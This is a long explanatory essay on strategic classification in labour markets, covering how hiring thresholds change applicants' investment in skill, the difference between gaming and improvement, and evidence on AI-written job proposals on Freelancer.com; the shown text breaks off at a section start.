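# Strategic classification in labour markets: how hiring rules change the skills of applicants

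## What it means for applicants to respond to a hiring rule

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when the people being judged know the rule and can change something about themselves before the decision. Hiring is a standard case, because an employer cannot see directly whether an applicant has the skill that a job needs. Instead, she hires applicants whose score on a test, an interview or a CV rating reaches a threshold. Applicants who know roughly where the threshold is will consider it when deciding whether to pay for training, so the rule changes the pool that the employer selects from. Economists have worked on the problem since the early 1970s, mostly to explain how groups with the same abilities could end up in different jobs. Computer scientists began studying it seriously in the 2010s because they worried that people would learn to fool the programs that classify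 them.

### A firm, a test and a training course

Suppose a firm wants engineers and announces that it will hire anyone who passes its competency test. The figures come from *Alternative models of discrimination*, a set of economics lecture notes. The job pays $100,000 a year, and applicants who don't get it earn $40,000 elsewhere. A qualified engineer produces $200,000 a year for the firm and an unqualified one produces nothing, so the firm gains $100,000 on a qualified hire and loses $100,000 on an unqualified one. It therefore makes sense to hire anyone who has at least a 50% chance of being qualified. All applicants start out unqualified, but any of them can become qualified by taking a $20,000 course. Qualified applicants always pass the test, and a third of unqualified applicants pass by luck.

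An applicant who takes the course is sure to get the job and keeps $80,000 after paying for the course. Without it, she has a one in three chance of $100,000 and a two in three chance of $40,000, which averages $60,000. So she takes the course, as does everyone else, and the firm's test looks excellent.

Suppose the firm now believes that only one in five applicants from some group is qualified. Out of 100 of them, it expects 20 to pass on skill and about 27 of the other 80 to pass by luck. An applicant who passes then has a 3 in 7 chance of being qualified. This is below the even odds the firm needs to hire, so it stops hiring from the group whatever the test result. Once members of the group learn this, none of them spends $20,000 on a course that won't get them hired. The firm's belief was wrong to begin with, and the applicants' sensible response leaves the group even less qualified than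 the firm believed. Had the firm started with the slightly higher estimate of one in four, a pass would have meant exactly even odds and it would have been willing to hire.

Employers adopt such rules on a large scale. Autor and Scarborough studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a test within about a year, and found that the median new hire stayed at least 10 percent longer. They attributed the gain to more precise screening, meaning that the stores judged much the same applicants more accurately. In the engineering case, the rule also changes what people do before they apply.

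### Who moves when, and who knows what

Much of the later work on hiring thresholds follows the order of events in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993).

| Step | What happens | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance gives each applicant a group and a cost of becoming qualified | Applicants know their own cost; employers never see it |
| 2 | Each applicant pays the cost or decides against it | Applicants act on the threshold they expect to face; employers cannot see the choice |
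| 3 | Applicants meet employers and a score appears | The employer sees the score and the group |
| 4 | The employer hires or rejects | She has the score and a belief about how many in the group are qualified |
| 5 | Both sides receive their payoffs | Employers learn from experience how many of their hires could do the job |

Coate and Loury had in mind fairly broad costs, such as working hard at school or acquiring good work habits. These costs differ from person to person, so the same threshold can persuade some applicants to invest but not others. In the engineering case everyone has the same cost, so everyone does the same thing. The employer can't find out who is qualified by asking applicants, because they all want the job whether or not they are qualified.

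Neither side needs to know much about the other. An applicant has to predict the threshold but can ignore what training costs other people. The employer doesn't need to know these costs either, as long as she has some belief about the group's qualification rate, the share of its members who are qualified.

Coate and Loury wrote about assigning workers to a better or a worse job, where each job pays everyone the same fixed wage. They studied assignment rather than pay because unequal pay for the same work flagrantly breaks the law and is fairly easy to detect, while unequal access to the better job is harder to see. Their reasoning also applies to hiring and promotion.

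### Reading a noisy score

A score is noisy when qualified people sometimes do badly and unqualified people sometimes do well. The engineering test had only two possible results, but most scores have many, so the employer must choose a cutoff.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the frequency of a score *s* is proportional to *s* among qualified applicants and to 1 − *s* among unqualified ones. A score of 0.5 is then equally common in both groups, a score of 0.8 is four times as common among the qualified, and a score of 0.2 is four times as common among the unqualified. The likelihood ratio is a score's frequency among the qualified divided by its frequency among the unqualified. If this ratio never falls as the score rises, the scores have a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that higher scores come more often from qualified people. This condition justifies using a threshold, because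 without it an employer might do better to hire applicants with middling scores and reject those with top scores. Fang and Moro (2010) point out in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that the condition loses no mathematical generality, because scores can always be relabelled in order of their likelihood ratio, though an actual employer can do this only if she knows the ratios.

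The likelihood ratio does not settle how probable it is that a given applicant is qualified. For that the employer also needs the qualification rate, and Bayes' rule combines the two. Write π for the rate, *q*(*s*) for how common the score is among the qualified and *u*(*s*) for how common it is among the unqualified:

chance of being qualified = π *q*(*s*) / [π *q*(*s*) + (1 − π) *u*(*s*)]

If an employer believes that half of a group is qualified, she puts the chance that a member who scores 0.8 is qualified at 80 percent. That chance falls to 50 percent if she believes that only one fifth of the group is qualified. She therefore judges two applicants with identical scores differently because of what she believes about the other members of their groups.

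She hires when the expected gain covers the expected loss, which works out as

*q*(*s*) / *u*(*s*) ≥ [(1 − π) / π] × [loss from an unqualified hire / gain from a qualified hire]

If loss and gain are equal, as they were for the engineers, her best threshold in this example is 1 − π. The threshold is 0.5 when her belief π is one half, and 0.8 when it is one fifth.

The employer can hire someone unqualified or turn away someone qualified. A threshold of 0.5 admits a quarter of the unqualified and rejects a quarter of the qualified. At 0.8, only 4 percent of the unqualified pass, but 64 percent of the qualified fail. No threshold eliminates both errors while the score is noisy, so the choice depends on which error costs more. An employer who thinks half the group is qualified, but who loses four times as much on a bad hire as she gains on a good one, would also choose 0.8. An auditor therefore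 can't tell from a high threshold alone whether the employer has a low opinion of the applicants or is filling a job in which mistakes are expensive.

### Where the subject comes from

The early models differ most in what they let applicants change. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, Phelps (1972) lets them change nothing. He compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to dine at the hotel, because finding out about each restaurant would take too much effort. In his model, a test score equals the applicant's true qualification plus a random error. The employer's best guess of that qualification is a weighted average of the applicant's own score and the average of the applicant's group, and the score gets more weight when it is more precise.

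Later writers tend to remember Phelps for the case in which scores are less precise for one group. His short article presents this last, as "a further case", after a lower group average and a wider spread of qualification within the group, but it matters most for thresholds. Suppose two groups both average 50, and the score has a weight of 0.8 in one and 0.5 in the other. An applicant who scores 70 gets a prediction of 66 in the first group and 60 in the second, while one who scores 30 gets 34 and 40. Noisier scores thus lower predictions for strong candidates and raise them for weak ones. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, objected that these effects cancel, so that groups of equal average ability receive equal average pay and the model fails to explain what it was meant to explain. They also recognised that the effects do not cancel if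 employers hire only from the top of the range, because the group with the noisier test then has the losses at the top without the gains at the bottom.

This account takes workers' abilities as given. In Lundberg and Startz (1983), as Fang and Moro describe it, workers can invest in their own productivity before taking Phelps's noisy test. The group with the noisier scores invests less, because employers see less of the resulting gain in productivity.

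Arrow (1971), in *The Theory of Discrimination*, a working paper published as a book chapter in 1973, had already treated skill as a choice, and his argument required no difference between the groups. In Fang and Moro's account of it, a firm must pay a fixed cost to find out whether a worker is skilled. The firm pays for two checks for each skilled worker it finds if half of a group is skilled, and for ten if a tenth is. Competition between firms takes this cost out of wages, so skilled workers earn less if they belong to the group that firms think is less skilled. Fewer members of that group then acquire the skill, which confirms the firms' belief. Fang and Moro object that no unskilled worker should accept the skilled job, because it would leave them with nothing while the unskilled job pays a wage. Coate and Loury kept Arrow's idea but avoided this problem by fixing wages and making the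 better job depend on firms' beliefs. They call beliefs that make themselves true self-confirming.

In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), applicants can change how they look to an employer without changing their productivity. Spence called attributes that a person can alter, chiefly education, signals, and those that a person cannot alter, such as race or age, indices. In one of his examples, half of the workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2. Education does not raise anyone's productivity, and a given amount of it costs the less productive workers twice as much. If employers pay 2 to anyone above a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else, there is a range of levels that only the more productive workers find worth reaching, which confirms the employers' belief that workers above that level produce more. Everyone is worse off than without education, when all workers would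 earn 1.5, because the less productive now earn 1 and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. Spence assumed that education was unproductive only for the example, and allowed that it may well be productive in practice.

He added that employers could settle on a higher cut-off for women than for equally productive men, and that their experience might never lead them to change it. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could last, since a productive woman could offer to work for slightly less in return for a lower cut-off, and others could follow until the gap closed. That may be right where applicants bargain individually, but it seems less likely at a firm with a published pass mark.

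The subject takes its name from computer science, where *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) described a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then alter his features, at a cost, before Jury classifies him. For example, a school might select pupils by the number of books in their household, because that number predicts how well a child does at school. Parents who hear of this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Jury's decision is correct only if it fits what Contestant was like before he changed anything. Every change in this game therefore counts as gaming, which raises the score without adding skill, unlike the engineers' course, which raised scores by improving skill. Hardt and colleagues thought that keeping the rule secret was a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work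 them out from the decisions.

### Reacting to the pool or committing to a rule

Jury commits to a classifier before applicants respond, whereas Coate and Loury's employer chooses the best threshold for the pool she faces, after applicants have decided whether to train. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies both kinds of employer in Coate and Loury's labour market, where applicants can raise their scores only by changing their skill. A reactive employer keeps resetting her threshold to suit the current pool. If she settles on a threshold, it is the best one for the pool it produces. An anticipating employer works out what pool each threshold would produce and commits to the threshold with the best result. The two employers generally end up with different thresholds.

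The graded score from earlier shows why. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 has led four in five applicants to become qualified. The best threshold for that pool is 0.2, and a reactive employer will move there. At 0.5, a qualified applicant had a 75 percent chance of the job and an unqualified one 25 percent, while at 0.2 the chances are 96 and 64 percent. The advantage from being qualified has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 32, so the next set of applicants has less reason to train. An anticipating employer may prefer to stay at 0.5, but she must then turn away people she would like to hire, such as an applicant who scores 0.4, who in this pool has a 73 percent chance of being qualified. If applicants suspect that she will hire in such cases, they will decide whether to train based on the threshold they expect rather than the one she announced.

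Commitment can also work in the other direction. The engineering firm that thought one in five of a group qualified would gain nothing from learning the whole mechanism. As long as it turns the group away, nobody in the group trains, and those who pass really have passed by luck. If the firm had committed beforehand to hiring everyone who passed, and applicants had believed it, all of them would have taken the course.

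## Find out whether applicants can raise the score without the skill

The engineering firm's test worked well because applicants could raise their scores only by taking the course. If someone had been selling the answers for $500, the firm would have seen the same high scores from people who couldn't do the job. So an employer who sets a threshold needs to know what applicants will change to reach it. In some models they change only the score. In others they divide their effort between learning the job and improving only what the employer sees. In Coate and Loury's model of the labour market they change only their skill, which then changes the score. Thresholds look most useful under this last assumption, which can fail once applicants have an easy way to raise the score without learning the job.

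### When only the score can change

In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, Contestant gains a fixed amount from acceptance, so he changes his features only if this costs less than he gains. Jury knows the costs and can allow for them. Suppose a school wants pupils from homes with at least 50 books, and parents would buy up to 40 books to secure a place. If the school asks for 50, every family with at least 10 books can make up the difference, so the rule excludes very few. If it asks for 90, only families that already had at least 50 will buy enough, and the school admits the pupils it wanted. But a family with 60 books then has to buy 30 more, which nobody will read, to show that it already had at least 50.

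The same reasoning works with several features if the effort of faking them adds up. An applicant aims for whichever accepted profile takes the least effort to reach. The employer therefore loses nothing by also accepting every other profile that takes at least as much effort, so she can estimate the effort for each feature, add up the estimates and set a threshold on the total. Each feature then counts according to how hard it is to fake, however well it predicted performance before applicants knew the rule. Hardt and colleagues tried the method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the effort estimates were only roughly correct.

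The weak point is the assumption about costs. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it makes the change between any two profiles free in at least one direction. If one CV shows strong coding and weak writing and another shows the reverse, an applicant could turn at least one of them into the other at no cost, which seems unrealistic. Hardt and colleagues proved that without the assumption, even getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding a rule that no small change would improve is also hard, in a related technical sense. An employer with a single score has an easier problem, but she still has to know what it would cost applicants to raise it, and a higher threshold is hardest on those with the highest costs.

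### When effort can go into skill or into tricks

An applicant preparing for an interview can learn the material or memorise answers from the internet. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use this example to argue against treating all effort as gaming. In their model, an applicant has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several actions. The employer can't see the actions. She sees features, such as a test mark, that depend on the effort behind them:

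*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(α₁ᵢ*x*₁ + α₂ᵢ*x*₂ + …)

Here *x*₁ is the effort that goes into action 1, α₁ᵢ is the rate at which that action raises feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ turns the total into a mark, with constant or diminishing returns. The employer combines the marks into an overall score, and the applicant chooses the mix of actions that gives him the highest score. The employer wants to combine the marks so that the applicant spends all his effort on learning.

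Their worked example is a class with a test and homework, but it also applies to an employer who uses a supervised test and a take-home task. An hour of study adds 2 to each mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the take-home mark only. If the employer looks at only one mark, applicants will cheat or copy, because that raises the mark more than studying does. If the employer averages the two marks, an hour of study adds 2 to the average, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If each extra hour adds as much as the last, study is the best choice as long as each mark has between one third and two thirds of the weight.

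The applicant would need two thirds of an hour of cheating and two thirds of an hour of copying to raise both marks as much as one hour of study does, so the tricks are slower. If each trick added 5 an hour instead of 3, the same marks would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour, and no weights could make study worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if an applicant can match every feature with less effort by other means, no rule that rewards higher features will get him to choose the intended action. They also prove that if he can't, some weighted sum of the features will.

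AI models can change the answer by speeding up one of the tricks. Suppose copying now adds 10 points an hour to the take-home task, while cheating on the supervised test still adds 3. An applicant can then match an hour of study with 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 1/5 of an hour of copying. That is less than an hour in total, so reweighting the two marks no longer helps. Adding a live interview, where study adds 2 points an hour and rehearsing answers adds 3, brings the total back up to about an hour and a half. But the employer has to know these rates. A plain pass mark also gives weaker incentives than a weighted sum, because someone certain to pass gains nothing from studying more.

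### Who improves, who games and who does nothing

Kleinberg and Raghavan's applicants know exactly how their effort will affect their scores. In practice, a rewritten CV or a month of study may help a lot or hardly at all. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models this uncertainty. The firm announces a threshold, and each applicant starts with a score and can game, improve or do nothing. Improvement takes more effort than gaming, but it tends to raise the score more, and it makes an unqualified applicant qualified. Each applicant weighs the effort an action takes against how much it raises the chance of getting the job.

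To see how applicants sort themselves, suppose the job is worth 1 to everyone, gaming costs 0.2 and improvement costs 0.5. Gaming adds 0 to 40 points to the score and improvement adds 40 to 80, with all values in each range equally likely. The firm hires applicants who score at least 80.

| Starting score | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Do nothing | Even improvement would work less than half the time, which doesn't cover its cost |
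| 20 to 68 | Improve | Improvement is certain to work from 40 upwards, and gaming is too unlikely to work |
| 68 to 80 | Game | Gaming works at least 70 percent of the time and costs 0.3 less |
| 80 or more | Do nothing | The applicant already passes |

The applicants who game are thus the ones who nearly pass. If improvement is somewhat harder relative to what it achieves, a second band of gaming can appear among applicants too far below the threshold for improvement to be worth the effort. If it is much harder, everyone who responds at all will game. Moving the threshold shifts the bands up or down but doesn't change which pattern appears. An employer whose applicants all game would therefore have to make improvement easier or gaming less effective to change that.

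If the firm raises its threshold to 90, the bands move up by 10 points, so applicants who start between 30 and 78 improve and those who start between 78 and 90 game. Suppose no unqualified applicant starts above 76. At the old threshold, unqualified applicants who started between 68 and 76 got in by gaming at least 70 percent of the time. At the new threshold, their best choice is to improve, so the firm gets qualified workers instead. This is why a firm that anticipates applicants' responses tends to be stricter than one that sets its threshold as if nobody would respond.

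Qualified applicants who start between 80 and 90 used to get in without doing anything. Now they have to do something, and gaming is their easiest option. The firm doesn't mind, because they can do the job, though up to a quarter of those at the bottom of this band will fail anyway. There is also a loss among weaker applicants, because those who start between 20 and 30 used to improve and now give up.

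Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove the general result under fairly demanding conditions, including symmetric score distributions and a large enough gap between the qualified and the unqualified. They relax some of these conditions in simulations based on American credit scores. There, a firm that anticipated people's responses still produced more improvement among the unqualified than a firm that ignored them. But where few people were qualified to begin with, the anticipating firm set the lower threshold of the two, so advising firms to be stricter isn't safe for every pool. The simulations also used costs from credit repair, where gaming cost about $300 and improving about $390, whereas learning a trade probably costs much more than editing a CV.

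It is also slower. Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, let skill build up gradually after an applicant makes an effort, and let a job lose value the longer the applicant has to wait for it. Skill in their model is the similarity *x* between the applicant's profile and the ideal one, and after *t* periods at effort *k* it satisfies

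1/*x*ₜ² − 1 = (1/*x*₀² − 1) / (1 + *k*)²ᵗ

With a threshold of 0.9 and an effort of 0.5, an applicant who starts at 0.8 reaches the threshold in two periods, and one who starts at 0.5 needs four. A threshold that looks reachable may therefore take too long for applicants who can't wait, whereas they can polish a CV in an afternoon.

### What AI did to cover letters

Before language models, a carefully tailored application worked rather like education in Spence's model, because it took time that strong applicants had more reason to spend. The best evidence on what happened after language models arrived comes from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online tasks and applicants send a price and a written proposal.

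Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to grade how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT came out, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it reflected effort and predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once AI writing was common, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took more effort were, if anything, less well tailored.

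*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) uses the launch of that tool to separate its effect from other changes. On 19 April 2023, without warning, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a proposal from the job description. Employers couldn't see who had the button or who used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs over eight months. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shares with the job post, and compared 3,853 workers who had access with 14,395 who didn't, before and after the launch. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written generic proposals gained the most, so the differences that employers had relied on shrank.

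Employers responded quickly. A callback on this platform means that the employer starts a private chat with the applicant. After the launch, the same difference in tailoring went with a 52 percent smaller difference in the chance of a callback, in comparisons of the same worker's applications that allowed for price and reputation. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36 percent even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. For these letters, it weakened by about half among employers who had hired before the launch and by a little over a quarter among the rest. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22 percent, but there was no such increase for job offers.

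The comparison between workers with and without access is good evidence that the tool changed the letters. The 52 percent figure is weaker evidence of the tool's effect on employers, because it compares the whole market before and after the launch, without an unaffected market for comparison. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch. A month-by-month estimate that accounts for GPT-4 still shows the drop beginning in the first month after the launch, so the tool probably explains a good part of it.

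Whether employers now hire worse people is harder to say. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay or in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed. Galdin and Silbert used their estimates from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The total gain to employers and workers fell by only 1 percent, partly because the weaker workers were cheaper. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, which would make work histories a poor substitute for letters. These results are compatible with those of Cui and colleagues if many workers of middling ability finish these small jobs well enough. A switch to work histories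 is also hard on newcomers, and 84 percent of the workers who applied in the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data had not yet won a job on the platform.

### When a test makes the skill worth having

An employer learns little about an applicant from a cover letter that anyone can produce, but may have a second source of information that is harder to fake. In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, Pal and Park (2026) ask when an interview can serve as that source. Their setting is mathematics and the theoretical sciences, where people can now use AI to produce strong papers without understanding the field.

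Applicants have high, medium or low potential, which recruiters can't see. Those with high or medium potential choose between deep study, which gives them understanding, and shallow study with AI, which takes less effort but gives them no understanding. High-potential applicants publish many papers either way, while medium-potential applicants do so only with AI. Low-potential applicants make no choice, and have few papers and no understanding. Recruiters see whether an applicant has many papers and whether she passes an interview. Applicants who understand the field always pass, and those who don't fail with probability τ, which is the accuracy of the interview.

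Suppose recruiters hire applicants who pass. Deep study costs δ more than shallow study and secures a job worth *W*. Shallow study secures it only if the test fails to catch the applicant, which happens with probability 1 − τ. Deep study is therefore worthwhile when *W* − δ ≥ (1 − τ)*W*, or more simply

τ*W* ≥ δ

Applicants will choose depth only if the accuracy of the test times the value of the job covers the extra cost of depth. At the engineering firm, the job was worth $60,000 more than the alternative and the test caught two thirds of unqualified applicants, so the product was $40,000, which is more than the $20,000 cost of the course. If an AI tool let three quarters of unqualified applicants pass, accuracy would fall to a quarter and the product to $15,000. Nobody would then take the course, even though the job, its pay and the course had not changed. Applicants break even on the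 course when the test catches one in three unqualified applicants.

Pal and Park find five possible equilibria, not counting those in which people randomise. The last column of the table gives the share of hires who understand their field if 30 percent of applicants have high potential, 50 percent medium and 20 percent low, and the test's accuracy is 0.9.

| Who studies deeply | Whom recruiters hire | Hires who understand |
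|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | No hires |
| High potential only | Those with many papers who pass | 86% |
| High and medium potential | Anyone who passes | 98% |
| Medium potential only | Those with few papers who pass | 96% |
| Nobody | Anyone with many papers | 0% |

If papers alone make a hire worthwhile, the last outcome is the only equilibrium. A better test then changes nothing, because recruiters hire even the people who fail it. If papers alone aren't enough, the outcome in which nobody studies and nobody gets a job is always possible. As at the engineering firm, recruiters who expect shallow study treat every pass as luck, so one person who studies deeply gains nothing. The second and third outcomes in the table therefore require the condition on accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee them. Recruiters must also value understanding enough, and applicants must expect them to hire people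 who pass.

In the fourth outcome, a long publication list counts against an applicant. Recruiters assume that anyone with many papers used AI. High-potential applicants can't avoid having many papers, so they have no reason to study, which makes the recruiters' assumption correct. This outcome appeared regularly when Pal and Park simulated applicants and recruiters who copy whatever works for their peers, mostly where recruiters cared a lot about understanding and little about papers. With an accuracy of only 0.5, high-potential applicants in these simulations rarely studied deeply.

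Applicants' beliefs about the test also matter, because those who think a rigorous interview is easy to bluff will prepare for an easy one. The model leaves out people who learn a field partly by working with AI, though they may be the most common kind of applicant for many jobs. It also holds the test's accuracy constant, when in reality accuracy is likely to fall as applicants find better ways to prepare.

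### Rewriting every CV

*Two Tickets Are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different defence for employers who screen CVs by computer. Applicants with a good language model can submit a CV that scores better than an equally qualified rival's. Under the "two-ticket" scheme, the employer runs every CV she receives through a language model, scores both the submitted and the rewritten version, and lets the applicant through if either one passes. Applicants who had no access to a good model get some of the same help. The paper's guarantees apply to an employer who sets the threshold high enough that no unqualified applicant passes and, within that limit, wants to accept as many qualified applicants as she can.

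Few employers can set such a threshold. If some unqualified applicants get through, the second version gives them another chance too. Suppose a rewritten CV passes half the time for a qualified applicant and a tenth of the time for an unqualified one. With two independent rewrites, the figures become 75 and 19 percent, so a qualified applicant is about four times as likely to pass as an unqualified one, down from five. The scheme also can't detect made-up experience, because a rewrite keeps the false claims and improves the wording. It usefully gives applicants more equal access to polished writing, but the employer still needs another way to find out who can do the job.

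### Checks that tell gaming from improvement

Scores usually rise after an employer publishes a hiring rule, but she can't tell from the rise alone whether applicants have become more skilled. The most useful check is how well people with a given score perform on the job. Suppose that 30 of every 100 applicants used to pass, and 24 of those 30, or 80 percent, could do the work. After the rule becomes known, 45 pass. If 36 of them can do the work, the share is still 80 percent and the extra passes reflect real skill. If only 24 can, the share has dropped to 53 percent, and the extra applicants have learned to pass the test without learning to do the work.

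This share is a safer measure than the correlation between score and performance. When every engineer took the course, every applicant passed and could do the job, so the test no longer predicted anything even though the rule had worked perfectly. The correlation can therefore vanish either because applicants game the test or because they all improve. On Freelancer.com, gaming fits better, since applicants could improve their tailoring by clicking a button. The employer also observes only the people she hires. If she hired a few applicants from just below the threshold, she would see whether it still separates good workers from bad ones.

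Performance data can take months to arrive, but some signs of gaming appear sooner. Skill tends to raise several measures at once, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, while a trick usually raises one. If take-home marks rise sharply and marks on a short supervised task don't change, gaming is the more likely reason. Applicants who narrowly fail and then pass on a second attempt are also worth checking, because in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model gaming is most attractive just below the threshold. A very short gap between attempts is another sign of gaming, since few people can learn a trade in a week.

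Records of effort are worth keeping where a platform has them, but they need careful interpretation. When higher scores stop going with more work, as happened with AI-written proposals, the score has probably become easy to raise. Yet Cui and colleagues also found that workers won more jobs with the AI drafts they had spent longer editing. They don't claim that the editing caused this, since people may put more effort into applying for jobs that suit them.

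## Describe what becoming qualified costs each group

At the engineering firm, the course cost every applicant $20,000 and the better chance of a job was worth $40,000, so they all took it. Real applicants' costs differ, and if one group has more people for whom the course is expensive, a rule that treats everyone alike will still produce fewer qualified applicants in that group.

### What to count

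The fee is often only part of the cost. An applicant who has to leave a $40,000 job for six months to take the course loses $20,000 in earnings, which raises her total cost to $40,000 and cancels the gain from qualifying. If she also has to borrow the fee or rent a room near the college, she is better off not training. Someone who can study at home in the evenings still gains $20,000. Learning difficulty also adds to the cost, since a person who learns half as fast gives up twice as much time.

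Other costs are less obvious. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller et al., 2018) mentions universities that stop the tenure clock for a year for both mothers and fathers. The policy widened the gap between men's and women's tenure rates, probably because fathers got more research done during the year. The paper also counts missing information as a cost. Many able students from poor families never apply to selective colleges, although financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them.

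A group may respond less to a hiring rule because its members have to pay more to qualify, because the same expense is a greater burden on them, or because they value the job less. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) show in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that all three lead to the same inequality in their model. The difference still matters when choosing a remedy, because a grant won't do much for people who expect the job to be unpleasant.

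### Three ways to write the cost down

The simplest model gives each person one fixed cost, drawn from a distribution for the group. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use this form, in which a person invests if

cost ≤ value of the job × (chance of being hired if qualified − chance if unqualified)

The right-hand side is the return to investing, and the group's qualification rate is the share of members whose cost is no higher than this return. A few people may have negative costs, meaning they would train even if it didn't improve their job prospects. This form suits a licence or a course that people either complete or don't.

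Where people choose how much to improve, the cost has to rise with the size of the improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives each feature a fixed price per unit. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, use a quadratic cost, so that each further step costs more than the last:

cost of improving by *m* = *C m*² / 2

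Suppose *C* is $48 in one group and $75 in another, and the job is worth an extra $60,000 to everyone. If reaching the threshold guarantees the job, applicants will improve by at most √(2 × 60,000 / *C*) points, which is 50 points in the first group and 40 in the second. If the threshold is 35 points above where they start, both groups make the effort, at costs of about $29,000 and $46,000. If it is 45 points above, the second group would have to pay about $76,000, more than the job's extra value, so none of its members try.

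Costs can also depend on how well earlier members of the group did. *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models a two-stage labour market in which becoming qualified costs less for people with more ability and for people whose group has recently had more good workers. Successful relatives and neighbours can presumably offer advice and contacts. Suppose personal costs are spread evenly between zero and $40,000, the return is $40,000, and a poor group record adds as much as $20,000 to each person's cost. If nobody in the last generation was qualified, everyone pays the full extra $20,000 and half of the group trains. The next generation pays only $10,000 extra and three quarters train, so the gap with a fully qualified group halves each generation. But if a poor record can add as much as $40,000, a group that starts half qualified stays half qualified forever, even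 though employers treat both groups alike and their members have the same abilities.

### How two groups can differ

With fixed costs, who invests depends on the spread of costs within a group as well as the average. The table shows qualification rates for three groups whose costs follow a bell curve, with spread measured as the standard deviation.

| Return to investing | Average $20,000, spread $10,000 | Average $30,000, spread $10,000 | Average $20,000, spread $5,000 |
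|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| $30,000 | 84% | 50% | 98% |
| $40,000 | 98% | 84% | Almost 100% |

The group with higher costs has a smaller qualified share than the first group at every return. The gap is widest at middling returns, where it reaches 38 percentage points, and it shrinks when the return is high enough to cover nearly everyone's costs. In the group with the narrow spread, most members have costs close to $20,000, so they tend to become qualified at about the same return. As the return passes that figure, the group goes from far behind the first group to ahead of it. At a return of $10,000, 2 percent of the higher-cost group and 2 percent of the narrow-spread group are qualified, so an auditor couldn't tell from that share whether a group had higher costs or a narrower spread.

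Penn and Patty ask when an employer can make equally accurate decisions about two groups and also have a pass mean the same thing in both. She needs the groups to have equal qualification rates. If one group's costs are higher throughout, she can equalise the rates only by offering that group a larger reward, which in hiring would mean unequal pay for the same job. If the two cost distributions cross at a positive cost, the same reward can produce equal rates. In the table, a return of $20,000 leaves the first and third groups both half qualified. In practice, the employer would have to set that return without seeing anyone's costs.

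A test can also measure skill less accurately in one group than in another, even when both groups face the same costs. Suppose the engineering firm's test is in some applicants' second language, and five in six qualified people in that group pass, as do half of the unqualified. Being qualified now raises the chance of a job by one third instead of two thirds, so the return falls from $40,000 to $20,000. With the costs in the table's first column, the qualification rate drops from 98 to 50 percent. This group needs a better test, but the firm might mistakenly conclude that the course is too expensive for them.

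This agrees with Lundberg and Startz, who found that people with noisier scores invest less. Emelianov and colleagues find the reverse when applicants compete for a limited number of places and the reward is very large. In their model, the employer knows how much effort each applicant made and relies on it more when the score is noisy. Luck in the score then matters less, so effort secures a place more reliably and the noisy group tries harder. If the employer ranks everyone by raw score instead, the noisy group again makes less effort, so I would not expect noise to change every group's effort in the same direction.

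In this model, differences in cost outweigh noise once the reward is large. If the low-cost group is big enough to fill every place, it takes nearly all of them. If half of applicants have low costs and 60 percent get a place, nearly everyone in the low-cost half gets in, but only about a fifth of the others do. The split is this large partly because the model gives everyone in a group the same cost. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) also finds that strategic effort makes underrepresentation worse when few candidates are selected.

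### When raising the score costs one group more

Hu and colleagues study how unequal costs between groups affect an employer's mistakes. In their model, the employer must publish one threshold for everyone. Applicants can raise their scores but not their skill, as when a preparation course teaches only test-taking tricks.

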